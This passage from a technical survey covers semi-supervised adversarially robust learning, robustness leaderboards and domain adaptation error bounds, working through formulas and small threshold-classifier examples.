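Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, prove that labels are partly replaceable for every hypothesis class on which robust learning is possible, without assuming a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Their algorithm, GRASS, has the same outline as robust self-training:

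1. It replaces each classifier $h$ in the class with a partial classifier $h^\star$, which outputs $\star$, an automatic error, wherever $h$ is unstable, like the corrupted classifier of Cullina and colleagues.
2. It learns from the labelled sample with the ordinary 0-1 loss on these partial classifiers, and obtains a classifier $h_1$ with a standard risk of at most $\varepsilon/3$.
3. It labels the unlabelled sample with $h_1$, choosing an arbitrary label wherever $h_1$ outputs $\star$.
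4. It runs a supervised robust learner, such as that of Montasser and colleagues, on the pseudo-labelled sample and outputs the result, $h_2$.

In the realisable case, some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, and the error guarantee follows from applying the labeller inequality twice. Replacing the true labels with those of $h_1$ raises that member's adversarial risk from zero to at most $\varepsilon/3$. The robust learner in step 4 comes within $\varepsilon/3$ of the best member's risk, so $h_2$ has an adversarial risk of at most $2\varepsilon/3$ against the pseudo-labels. Returning to the true labels adds at most another $\varepsilon/3$, for a total of at most $\varepsilon$.

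The number of labels depends on a dimension called $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal{U}}$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every labelling while keeping each label constant throughout the input's perturbation set. It never exceeds the ordinary VC dimension and can be far smaller. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with Euclidean perturbations of length up to $\gamma$, Attias and colleagues give it as $1/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and 3,072 coordinates, this is 100, while the VC dimension is 3,073. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample sizes are

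$$m_{\text{labelled}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal{U}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},\qquad m_{\text{unlabelled}}\approx\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\mathrm{VC}^*+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mathrm{VC}^*$ is the dual VC dimension. The second number is also the known guarantee for a fully supervised learner, so the total amount of data stays about the same.

A third measure, the robust shattering dimension $\mathrm{RS}_{\mathcal{U}}$, lies between $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal{U}}$ and $\mathrm{VC}$ and gives a lower bound on the total number of examples. It counts points that an adversary can reach from two different inputs, one that a robust classifier would have to label "positive" and the other "negative". A learner that doesn't know which of the two inputs occurs cannot know how to label the shared point. If the number of unlabelled inputs is finite, the labelled and unlabelled samples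 together must contain at least about $\mathrm{RS}_{\mathcal{U}}/\varepsilon$ examples. For some classes $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal{U}}$ is zero and $\mathrm{RS}_{\mathcal{U}}$ is arbitrarily large, so the number of labels saved has no limit, whereas ordinary learning has no comparable gap.

The guarantee is weaker in the agnostic case, where even the best member of the class has an adversarial risk $\eta>0$. The labeller's standard risk is now up to $\eta+\varepsilon/3$, and each of the two uses of the inequality adds this amount, giving a final bound of $3\eta+\varepsilon$. If the best member has an adversarial risk of 5 per cent, GRASS guarantees only about 15 per cent. Reaching $\eta+\varepsilon$ requires at least about $\mathrm{RS}_{\mathcal{U}}/\varepsilon^2$ labelled examples, even if the learner knows the entire distribution of inputs. Attias and colleagues also show that with a number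 of labels proportional to $\mathrm{VC}_{\mathcal{U}}$, no learner can guarantee a multiple of $\eta$ below 1.5 for every class. The best possible multiple, between 1.5 and 3, was an open question.

Unlabelled data don't remove the need for improper learning either, because for some classes a proper learner fails with any finite number of labelled and unlabelled examples. If a proper learner knows exactly which inputs can occur, however, it succeeds in the realisable case. It discards every classifier that is unstable at any of those inputs, then learns from labels in the ordinary way.

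### Unlabelled data from another domain

The results so far mostly assume that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, study self-training when they do not. (This is a different group from the Deng and colleagues who study robustness transfer.) They extend the Gaussian model by passing the Gaussian inputs through a possibly nonlinear function, and measure the distance between the domains by

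$$d_\nu=\frac{\max_{i=1,2}\|\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two classes in the labelled domain, and $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$ are those of the two groups in the unlabelled domain. If $d_\nu$ is below a constant no larger than 1/4, and some regularity conditions hold, a fixed number of labels and about $\gamma^2\sqrt d\log d$ unlabelled inputs give an adversarial risk of at most 1 per cent. If $d_\nu$ is 1/2 or more, the worst such domain leads to an adversarial risk of at least 49 per cent, though other domains this distant may still help.

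Unlabelled data from another domain can be at least as useful as unlabelled data from the original one. In one example, the classes are half as far apart in the unlabelled domain as in the labelled one, yet self-training on the shifted data gives an adversarial risk no higher than self-training on unshifted data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect. They also consider domains that are far apart but share $m$ informative features out of $d$. The unlabelled data can then be used to identify those features, and the number of labels needed grows with $\sqrt m$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

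In their main experiment, Deng, Zhang and their co-authors collected about 500,000 images from Bing in a few hours by searching for words related to the CIFAR-10 categories. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with the search categories on only 68 per cent of the images. Robust self-training on them still gave 58.8 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4 per cent for TRADES. This gain of 3.4 percentage points is about half of what Carmon and colleagues obtained from the same number of Tiny Images. When Deng, Zhang and their co-authors added more noise to the unlabelled SVHN images, the gain from using those images shrank.

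### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench gives a highest CIFAR-10 accuracy of 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. The average over all 98 networks is 53.44 per cent. The networks date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard does not cover newer ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead gives first place to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with an accuracy of 73.71 per cent. The rankings probably differ because RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks when they are stronger than AutoAttack, while Bunzel uses only the AutoAttack figures.

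Additional images played a part in much of the progress since 2019:

| Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The networks in the first and last rows also differ in size and training, so the gap of about 21 points between them cannot all be attributed to the images. The 6.5-point gap between TRADES and the network of Carmon and colleagues is better evidence of the images' effect, since both use the TRADES loss and the later network is slightly smaller. More data can also outweigh a considerable difference in size, since a 2021 network on RobustBench with about a quarter of the TRADES network's parameters reached 58.50 per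 cent after training on 100 million synthetic images.

The leaderboard's extra-data column understates this dependence. It marks the network of Carmon and colleagues as using extra data, but not the small network trained on 100 million synthetic images.

If a generator produces a synthetic image on request for the category "ship", the requested category serves as the pseudo-label and the generator acts as the labeller. The labeller inequality then bounds the effect of images that do not show the requested category, but only for adversarial risk on synthetic images. A bound for real photographs needs a further term for the difference between the synthetic and real distributions.

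## How do disagreement bounds work in domain adaptation?

Disagreement bounds in domain adaptation limit a classifier's target risk to at most its source risk plus two terms. The first, the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change between the domains, and it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. The second, the ideal joint error, is the smallest sum of source and target risk that a single classifier can reach, and computing it requires target labels.

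### From the true labels to an ideal classifier

Let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the smallest sum of source and target risk, so that the ideal joint error is $\lambda=R_{\mathcal{S}}(h^*)+R_{\mathcal{T}}(h^*)$. The divergence is

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,h')-\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,h')\big|.$$

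Ben-David and colleagues prove their bound in three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)&\le R_{\mathcal{T}}(h^*)+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,h^*)\\
&\le R_{\mathcal{T}}(h^*)+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})\\
&\le R_{\mathcal{T}}(h^*)+R_{\mathcal{S}}(h^*)+R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}).
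\end{aligned}$$

The last line is $R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\frac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})+\lambda$.

The first line uses the triangle inequality to replace the true target labels with the outputs of $h^*$, so $\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,h^*)$ is the standard risk of $h$ on the target distribution relabelled by $h^*$. The second line replaces this disagreement with the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on the source domain. The two differ by at most half the divergence, because the divergence is defined over every pair of hypotheses in the class, including $h$ and $h^*$. The third line uses the triangle inequality again to return to the true source labels.

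In domain adaptation, the labeller $h^*$ is unknown because finding it requires target labels, whereas the labeller in robust self-training was a network that anyone could run. The proof only needs $h^*$ to belong to $\mathcal{H}$. Since we don't know which member it is, the bound takes the supremum over all pairs in $\mathcal{H}$.

To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then look for a classifier that tells the domains apart. Each candidate classifier corresponds to a region where two members of $\mathcal{H}$ give different labels, or to the complement of such a region. If the best candidate misclassifies a fraction $a$ of the source inputs and $b$ of the target inputs, half the divergence is $1-a-b$. Finding the best candidate is intractable for most useful hypothesis classes, so in practice they minimise a convex substitute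 for the error. Using a poor domain classifier underestimates the divergence, much as using a weak attack underestimates instability.

With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound for a class of VC dimension $d$ also needs a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For lines in the plane, with $m=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.32.

Restricting the comparison to disagreement regions makes estimation possible. Total variation distance compares the two distributions on every event, and Ben-David and colleagues note that it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. It can also make the bound far too loose. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with the source uniform on the even numbers and the target uniform on the odd numbers. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum. But two threshold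 classifiers disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, where the counts of even and odd numbers differ by at most one, so half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.002.

### An example with thresholds

Let the source distribution be uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target distribution uniform on $[0.5,1.5]$. The true label is positive for inputs of at least 0.3, and the class contains every classifier that labels inputs positive at or above some threshold. The classifier $h$ has its threshold at 0.2, so it errs only between 0.2 and 0.3. Its source risk is therefore 0.1, and its target risk is 0 because every target input is at least 0.5.

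Thresholds at 0 and 0.5 disagree on half the source inputs and on no target input. No pair of thresholds has a larger difference between its source and target disagreement rates, so half the divergence is 0.5. The ideal joint error is zero because the true rule belongs to the class. The bound is therefore $0.1+0.5+0=0.6$.

Two steps in the proof raise the bound from 0 to 0.6. The first line is exact, since $h$ and $h^*$ never disagree on the target. They disagree on the source with probability 0.1, so the change from source to target is $-0.1$, and adding it would give a bound of 0. Taking the absolute value of the change raises the bound to 0.2, and replacing it with the largest change for any pair adds the remaining 0.4. Later bounds that tighten the divergence mostly reduce the slack from these two steps.

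### Other losses

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the divergence to other losses, including those for regression, where the output is a number. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}\,L(h'(x),h(x))-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\,L(h'(x),h(x))\Big|.$$

For the 0-1 loss, this quantity is half the HΔH-divergence. The paper's main bound requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. The absolute difference qualifies, but the squared difference does not, because the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, while those between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

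Let $h_{\mathcal{S}}^*$ and $h_{\mathcal{T}}^*$ be the best classifiers for the source and for the target. For the 0-1 loss, the bound of Mansour and colleagues is

$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)\le R_{\mathcal{T}}(h_{\mathcal{T}}^*)+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,h_{\mathcal{S}}^*)+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h_{\mathcal{S}}^*,h_{\mathcal{T}}^*)+\mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}).$$

One way to prove it is to relabel the target with $h_{\mathcal{T}}^*$, move the disagreement to the source, and split it there at $h_{\mathcal{S}}^*$.

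Mansour and colleagues' bound compares $h$ with the best target classifier and can be as small as a third of Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Suppose the domains are identical and $h$ is the best classifier in the class, with a risk of 10 per cent. Mansour and colleagues' bound is then exactly 10 per cent. Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 30 per cent, because it adds an ideal joint error of 20 per cent to the source risk.

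Mansour and colleagues' bound can also be the larger of the two. In the threshold example, let the source labels still change at 0.3 but the target labels change at 0.51. If $h$ has its threshold at 0.3, its source risk is 0 and its target risk is 0.01, so the ideal joint error is 0.01 and Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 0.51. The best target classifier has its threshold at 0.51 and disagrees with the best source classifier on 21 per cent of source inputs, so Mansour and colleagues' bound is 0.71.

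Mansour and colleagues also reduce the discrepancy by weighting the source examples unequally in training. For thresholds on a line, the best weighting gives each source point a weight equal to the share of target points between it and the next source point. No weighting helps where there are no source points. In the original example, half of the target inputs are above 1, beyond every source input, so the discrepancy stays at about 0.5.

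### Why the ideal joint error needs target labels

Two situations can produce identical labelled source data and identical unlabelled target data but have very different ideal joint errors. In the threshold example, every input above 0.3 is "positive". If inputs above 1 were "negative" instead, the labelled source examples would not change, because the source contains no such inputs, and the unlabelled target inputs would not change either. But $h$ would now err on half of the target, and the ideal joint error would rise from 0 to 0.5. Any estimate of the target risk based on these data would be the same in both situations, so it would be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

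Covariate shift holds in both situations, since a single rule labels both domains. The bound is still correct in the second, but it is vacuous because it equals $0.1+0.5+0.5=1.1$. Redko and colleagues list several impossibility results for learners that have only unlabelled target data. Some of these results assume covariate shift and conditions on the divergence and the ideal joint error. Of the 24 entries in their table of adaptation bounds, 16 contain a term that cannot be estimated.

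A large ideal joint error $\lambda$ is most harmful when an algorithm does not account for it. Many methods train a feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an input into the numbers the classifier uses, to make the two domains look alike. This lowers the divergence but can raise $\lambda$. Suppose the source contains the inputs 0 ("negative") and 1 ("positive"), and the target contains 2 ("positive") and 3 ("negative"), in equal numbers within each domain. A feature extractor that sends 0 and 2 to one value, and 1 and 3 to another, makes the domains indistinguishable, so the divergence is zero. A classifier on these features can reach zero source risk, but it then mislabels every target input. Every classifier on these features has source and target risks that add up to 1, so $\lambda=1$, and this cannot be detected from the source labels and unlabelled target inputs used in training.

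### Fixing one of the classifiers

The supremum in the HΔH-divergence covers every pair of classifiers, although the proof only needs pairs that include $h$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, a different group from the one behind TRADES, therefore fix $h$ and drop the absolute value. Their disparity discrepancy is

$$d_{h,\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})=\sup_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big(\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h',h)-\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h',h)\big),$$

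which is the largest disagreement discrepancy that any $h'$ in the class can have with $h$. It can replace half the HΔH-divergence in the second line of the proof, because $h^*$ is one of the candidates for $h'$.

In the threshold example, the worst $h'$ has its threshold at 1.5. It disagrees with $h$ on all of the target and on 80 per cent of the source, a difference of 0.2, so the bound falls from 0.6 to $0.1+0.2=0.3$. Zhang, Liu and their co-authors assume that the class stays the same when labels are swapped, so it would also contain classifiers that label points below a threshold as positive. The one with its threshold at 0.5 disagrees with $h$ on all of the target but only 70 per cent of the source. Including these classifiers makes the bound $0.1+0.3=0.4$.

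Fixing $h$ also means that the labels come from $h$ itself instead of the unknown $h^*$. Finding the worst $h'$ is then a training problem with known pseudo-labels, and later work uses this approach to compute error bounds.

For networks with more than two classes, Zhang, Liu and colleagues replace the 0-1 loss with a margin loss. It is 1 if the score of the given label does not exceed the highest score among the other labels, and falls to 0 once half the lead reaches a chosen margin $\rho$. They call the resulting quantity the margin disparity discrepancy, $d^{(\rho)}$, and prove that

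$$R_{\mathcal{T}}(h_f)\le R_{\mathcal{S}}^{(\rho)}(f)+d^{(\rho)}_{f,\mathcal{F}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T})+\lambda^{(\rho)},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of scoring functions, $h_f$ predicts the label with the highest score under $f$, and the superscript $(\rho)$ marks risks that use the margin loss. A larger margin makes the sampling error smaller but the loss harder to reduce. The guarantee from samples includes a term of $2k^2/\rho$ times a Rademacher complexity, where $k$ is the number of classes. With 31 classes and $\rho=1$, that term alone exceeds 1 unless the complexity is below about 0.0005.

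The training method based on this bound averaged 88.9 per cent accuracy on Office-31, a set of 4,652 images of objects from three domains, compared with 87.7 for the best earlier method and 76.1 for a network without adaptation. On VisDA-2017, where the source consists of computer renderings and the target of real images, it reached 74.6 per cent, compared with 70.0 for the best earlier method. Training uses a version of cross-entropy instead of the margin loss, whose gradients are too small for gradient methods to work well.

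These accuracies are not evidence that the bound is tight. On one Office-31 task, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the auxiliary classifier, which serves as $h'$, without training the features to reduce the discrepancy. The discrepancy soon reached its maximum of 1. A network can evidently agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it almost everywhere on the target, so the bound is vacuous for these features. Training the features against the auxiliary classifier lowers the discrepancy, but the effect on $\lambda$ is unknown.

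### Averaging over classifiers

PAC-Bayesian bounds average over classifiers, whereas the previous bounds take the worst case. For a set of classifiers, called voters, with weights $Q$, let $\bar R(Q)$ be their average risk and $\bar d(Q)$ the average disagreement between two voters drawn independently according to $Q$. Germain, Habrard and their co-authors introduced the domain disagreement $|\bar d_{\mathcal{S}}(Q)-\bar d_{\mathcal{T}}(Q)|$ in 2013. It is at most half the HΔH-divergence, because the average change in disagreement cannot exceed the largest change for any pair. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) presents it as easy to estimate from samples.

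The 2013 bound states that

$$\bar R_{\mathcal{T}}(Q)\le\bar R_{\mathcal{S}}(Q)+\big|\bar d_{\mathcal{S}}(Q)-\bar d_{\mathcal{T}}(Q)\big|+\lambda(Q).$$

Here $\lambda(Q)$ is the risk of the best target weights plus the disagreement between those weights and $Q$ on each of the two domains. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one classifier, two voters drawn from $Q$ never disagree, so the domain disagreement is zero however different the domains are. $\lambda(Q)$ then has to cover everything the first two terms miss. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2016), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, call this term's dependence on the learned weights a major weakness of their earlier work, because the earlier algorithm ignores $\lambda(Q)$ while changing $Q$.

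Their second bound removes this dependence. When there are two labels and two voters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are wrong or both are right. Hence

$$\bar R(Q)=\tfrac12\bar d(Q)+\bar e(Q),$$

where $\bar e(Q)$ is the probability that two independently drawn voters are both wrong. Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the disagreement on the target. The joint error $\bar e$ needs labels, so Germain and colleagues transfer only that part from the source. In its simplest form, their bound is

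$$\bar R_{\mathcal{T}}(Q)\le\tfrac12\bar d_{\mathcal{T}}(Q)+\beta_\infty\,\bar e_{\mathcal{S}}(Q)+\eta.$$

The factor $\beta_\infty$ is the largest ratio of target to source probability over labelled examples the source can produce. The term $\eta$ covers target examples the source never produces. It equals their total probability times the worst risk of any voter on them. Neither quantity depends on $Q$, so the learning algorithm can tune $\beta_\infty$ as a hyperparameter and omit $\eta$ without changing which weights minimise the bound.

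When the domains are identical, $\beta_\infty=1$ and $\eta=0$, so the bound is exact, whereas the bound of Ben-David and colleagues still adds the ideal joint error. In the threshold example, with all the weight on $h$, $\beta_\infty=1$ but $\eta=0.5$, because half of the target is outside the source and a voter with its threshold at 1.5 errs on all of that half. The bound is 0.6 again. If the set of voters contains only thresholds up to 1, $\eta$ is zero and the bound falls to 0.1.

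Computing the second bound still generally requires target labels, because $\beta_\infty$ and $\eta$ are defined over labelled examples. An example counts towards $\eta$ if the target gives its input a label that the source never gives it. Germain and colleagues point out that, under covariate shift, one can estimate the ratio from unlabelled inputs alone.

### More labels and other divergences

With more than two labels, two voters can disagree and both be wrong. Half the disagreement plus the joint error may then exceed the average risk, but it remains an upper bound. The divergence is harder to handle because there are nine ways to disagree with $h$ when there are ten labels, but only one when there are two. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia et al., 2022) provides PAC-Bayesian bounds for this setting and ways to approximate their multiclass divergences.

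Another line of work replaces the difference between disagreements with an $f$-divergence, which averages a convex function $f$ of the ratio between two distributions. One such divergence, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite when applied directly to the threshold example, because the target produces inputs above 1 and the source does not. In *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compare the domains only through disagreement with a fixed classifier, and obtain the bound of Ben-David and colleagues as a special case. In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao (2024) refine this discrepancy by removing an absolute value and adding a scaling parameter.

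A short derivation for the Kullback-Leibler case shows what such a bound can gain. For two probabilities, let

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Let $K_h$ be the largest value of $\mathrm{kl}(\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{T}}(h,h')\,\|\,\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{S}}(h,h'))$ over all $h'$ that disagree with $h$ more often on the target than on the source. If the ideal joint error is zero, the source and target risks of $h$ are its disagreements with $h^*$. The target risk is therefore at most the largest $q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(q\|R_{\mathcal{S}}(h))\le K_h$. For three classifiers in the threshold example, this gives:

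| Threshold of $h$ | Source risk | Bound with $h$ fixed | Kullback-Leibler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The bound with $h$ fixed stays at 0.30 because its discrepancy rises by as much as the source risk falls. The Kullback-Leibler bound falls to zero with the source risk. If $h$ and $h^*$ never disagree on the source, they cannot disagree on the target either, because that would make $K_h$ infinite, and here it is finite. The Kullback-Leibler bound's advantage is greatest for accurate classifiers, and at a source risk of 0.10 the simpler bound is better.

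### When people respond to the classifier

Sometimes the classifier causes the shift. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*. A loan applicant has \$40,000 of debt and \$20,000 of savings, and the lender's rule penalises each dollar of debt twice as much as it rewards a dollar of savings. The applicant therefore uses all the savings to pay off half the debt, which raises the score but leaves net worth unchanged.

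Chen and colleagues call $R_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)$ the induced risk, where $\mathcal{D}(h)$ is the distribution after people respond to $h$. These responses act like an attack map, since they move inputs in a way that depends on $h$. As with attacks, we must decide which label a moved input should carry. Classic work on strategic classification keeps the applicant's original label, as constant-in-the-ball risk does. In one of their two main settings, Chen and colleagues instead assume covariate shift, so applicants who change their features can also change their true qualification.

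With $\mathcal{D}(h)$ as the target, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues applies unchanged:

$$R_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)\le R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)+\lambda_{\mathcal{S},\mathcal{D}(h)}+\tfrac12d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{D}(h)).$$

Both added terms now depend on $h$, so choosing a classifier with a lower source risk may increase them. Computing them also requires $\mathcal{D}(h)$, which is usually unavailable before deployment. Chen and colleagues suggest simulating the new inputs with an assumed model of how people respond.

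A second upper bound compares $h$ with the classifier $g$ that has the lowest induced risk:

$$R_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)-R_{\mathcal{D}(g)}(g)\le\tfrac12\big(\lambda+R_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)+R_{\mathcal{D}(g)}(h)\big)+\tfrac12d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}(h),\mathcal{D}(g)),$$

where $\lambda$ is the ideal joint error of $\mathcal{D}(h)$ and $\mathcal{D}(g)$. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to estimate the lowest achievable induced risk from the induced risk of an available classifier. It cannot give a positive lower estimate, however. Applying the bound of Ben-David and colleagues to $h$ on these two distributions shows that the right-hand side is already at least $R_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)$, so the inequality would hold even if the lowest induced risk were zero.

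Under covariate shift they obtain a more specific result for the classifier $s$ with the lowest source risk:

$$R_{\mathcal{D}(s)}(s)-R_{\mathcal{D}(g)}(g)\le\sqrt{R_{\mathcal{S}}(g)}\,\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\omega_s)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\omega_g)}\Big).$$

The weight $\omega_h(x)$ is the probability of $x$ after people respond to $h$ divided by its probability before. If nobody responds, both variances are zero and training on the source adds no error.

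They apply this to people with a single feature, uniform on $[0,1]$, who can raise it by up to $B$ to pass a threshold and are more likely to succeed the closer they start. Their stated bound is $\sqrt{\tfrac{2B}{3}R_{\mathcal{S}}(g)}$, but the constant appears too small. For a threshold of at least $B$, the people who leave the region just below it alone contribute $B/3$ to the variance. If this holds for both $s$ and $g$, the theorem gives at least $\sqrt{\tfrac{4B}{3}R_{\mathcal{S}}(g)}$. With $B=0.15$ and a source risk of 10 per cent for $g$, this raises the bound from 10 percentage points to about 14.

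Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let $\Delta_Y$ be the change in the share of people whose true label is "positive", and $\Delta_h$ the change in the share whom $h$ labels "positive". Then

$$\max\{R_{\mathcal{S}}(h),R_{\mathcal{D}(h)}(h)\}\ge\tfrac12\big(|\Delta_Y|-|\Delta_h|\big).$$

On any distribution, the shares of positive labels and positive predictions can differ by at most the risk. If the share of applicants who would repay rises from 50 to 70 per cent but the share approved rises only from 50 to 52, the lender's rule must have a risk of at least 9 per cent before or after the change. If applicants only game the rule, their true labels stay the same, so the bound is zero or negative.

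A corollary replaces $|\Delta_h|$ with the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions. Chen and colleagues say that this version needs no information about the induced distribution, but its formula still includes the new input distribution and the new share of positive labels. Under covariate shift, the bound is never positive, because the share of positive labels cannot change by more than the total variation distance.

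Their other main setting is target shift, in which the share of each label changes but the inputs within each label keep the same distribution. The lower bound there becomes

$$\tfrac12|\Delta_Y|\,\big(1-|\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}|\big),$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of truly positive and truly negative people whom $h$ labels "positive". With a TPR of 90 per cent, an FPR of 10 per cent and a 20-point change in the share of positives, the bound is 2 per cent, while the actual risk is 10 per cent both before and after.

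Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on synthetic data and on credit scores from a data set of more than 300,000 records, simulating the responses in both cases. Training on the source gave a higher induced risk than the lowest achievable, and the gap stayed within the upper bounds, though these were rather loose under covariate shift. Because the researchers chose the response rules themselves, the tests don't show how well the bounds would predict the effect of a real lender's rule.

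## What if the target domain is also attacked?

If an adversary can perturb the target inputs, the adaptation bounds keep their three terms, but at least one must account for the perturbations. A classifier's adversarial risk on the target is at most the sum of its source risk, a divergence between the source and the attacked target, and an ideal joint error, which still can't be computed without target labels. Published bounds differ in which of these terms includes the attack. In one small example, the bounds range from 0.3 to 1.3, although the true risk is zero.

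### Treating attacked inputs as the target domain

The simplest case has no natural shift. The source is the clean data, and the target is the same data after an attack. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, apply the bound of Mansour and colleagues to this pair. Let $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the attacked distribution, in which every moved input keeps its original label, and let $h^*_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $h^*_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the best classifiers in the class for the clean and the attacked data. For the 0-1 loss, the bound is

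$$R_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{adv}}}(h)\le R_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{adv}}}(h^*_{\mathrm{adv}})+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,h^*_{\mathcal{D}})+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h^*_{\mathcal{D}},h^*_{\mathrm{adv}})+\mathrm{disc}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

The four terms are, in order:

- the lowest risk that any classifier in the class can reach on the attacked data;
- the disagreement between $h$ and the best clean classifier;
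- the disagreement between the best clean classifier and the best one for attacked data, which Levi and colleagues call the trade-off;
- the discrepancy distance between clean and attacked inputs.

The bound requires no labels beyond those of the clean data, because a perturbed input keeps the label of the original. Those labels are also enough to measure adversarial risk directly, so the bound is useful only as a guide to training.

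It also treats $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ as fixed, whereas a real attack depends on $h$. In the first threshold example, inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $h$ is the true rule. Suppose the adversary moves every input in $[0,0.1)$ down by 0.1 and every input in $[-0.1,0)$ up by 0.1. The two intervals swap places, so the inputs are still uniform on $[-1,1]$ and the discrepancy is zero. Yet $h$ errs on all the moved inputs, which are a tenth of the total. The bound is exact here. The best threshold for the moved data is 0.1 (or $-0.1$), with a risk of 0.05, and it disagrees with $h$ on 5 per cent of clean inputs, so the bound is $0.05+0+0.05+0=0.1$. But matching the distributions of clean and attacked inputs is not enough to make a classifier robust.

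DIAL, the training method of Levi and colleagues, still aims to make the network's internal features similar for clean and attacked inputs. It trains a second classifier to distinguish the two kinds of input from those features, and trains the feature extractor to make that classifier fail. This approach comes from domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), a standard method in domain adaptation, and DIAL adds it to an existing robust loss. In one version, removing the domain classifier leaves exactly TRADES, so comparing the two isolates the classifier's effect. On CIFAR-10, the domain classifier raised accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack from 56.60 to 58.43 per cent. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, accuracy rose only from 53.08 to 53.75 per cent, a gain nearly two thirds smaller. Clean accuracy rose by 0.33 points.

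On SVHN, the gain under AutoAttack was 5.75 points. The baseline there was standard adversarial training, which uses a different robust loss, so the domain classifier may explain only part of the gain.

### Attacking both domains

With real domain shift, one option is to attack the source as well as the target. Deng and colleagues, in their work on robustness transfer, compare two classifiers at the same perturbed point. In the terms used here, the attacked disagreement is

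$$\mathrm{adis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,h')=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\exists z\in\mathcal{U}(x):h(z)\neq h'(z)],$$

and the adversarial HΔH-discrepancy is the largest change in this quantity between the domains:
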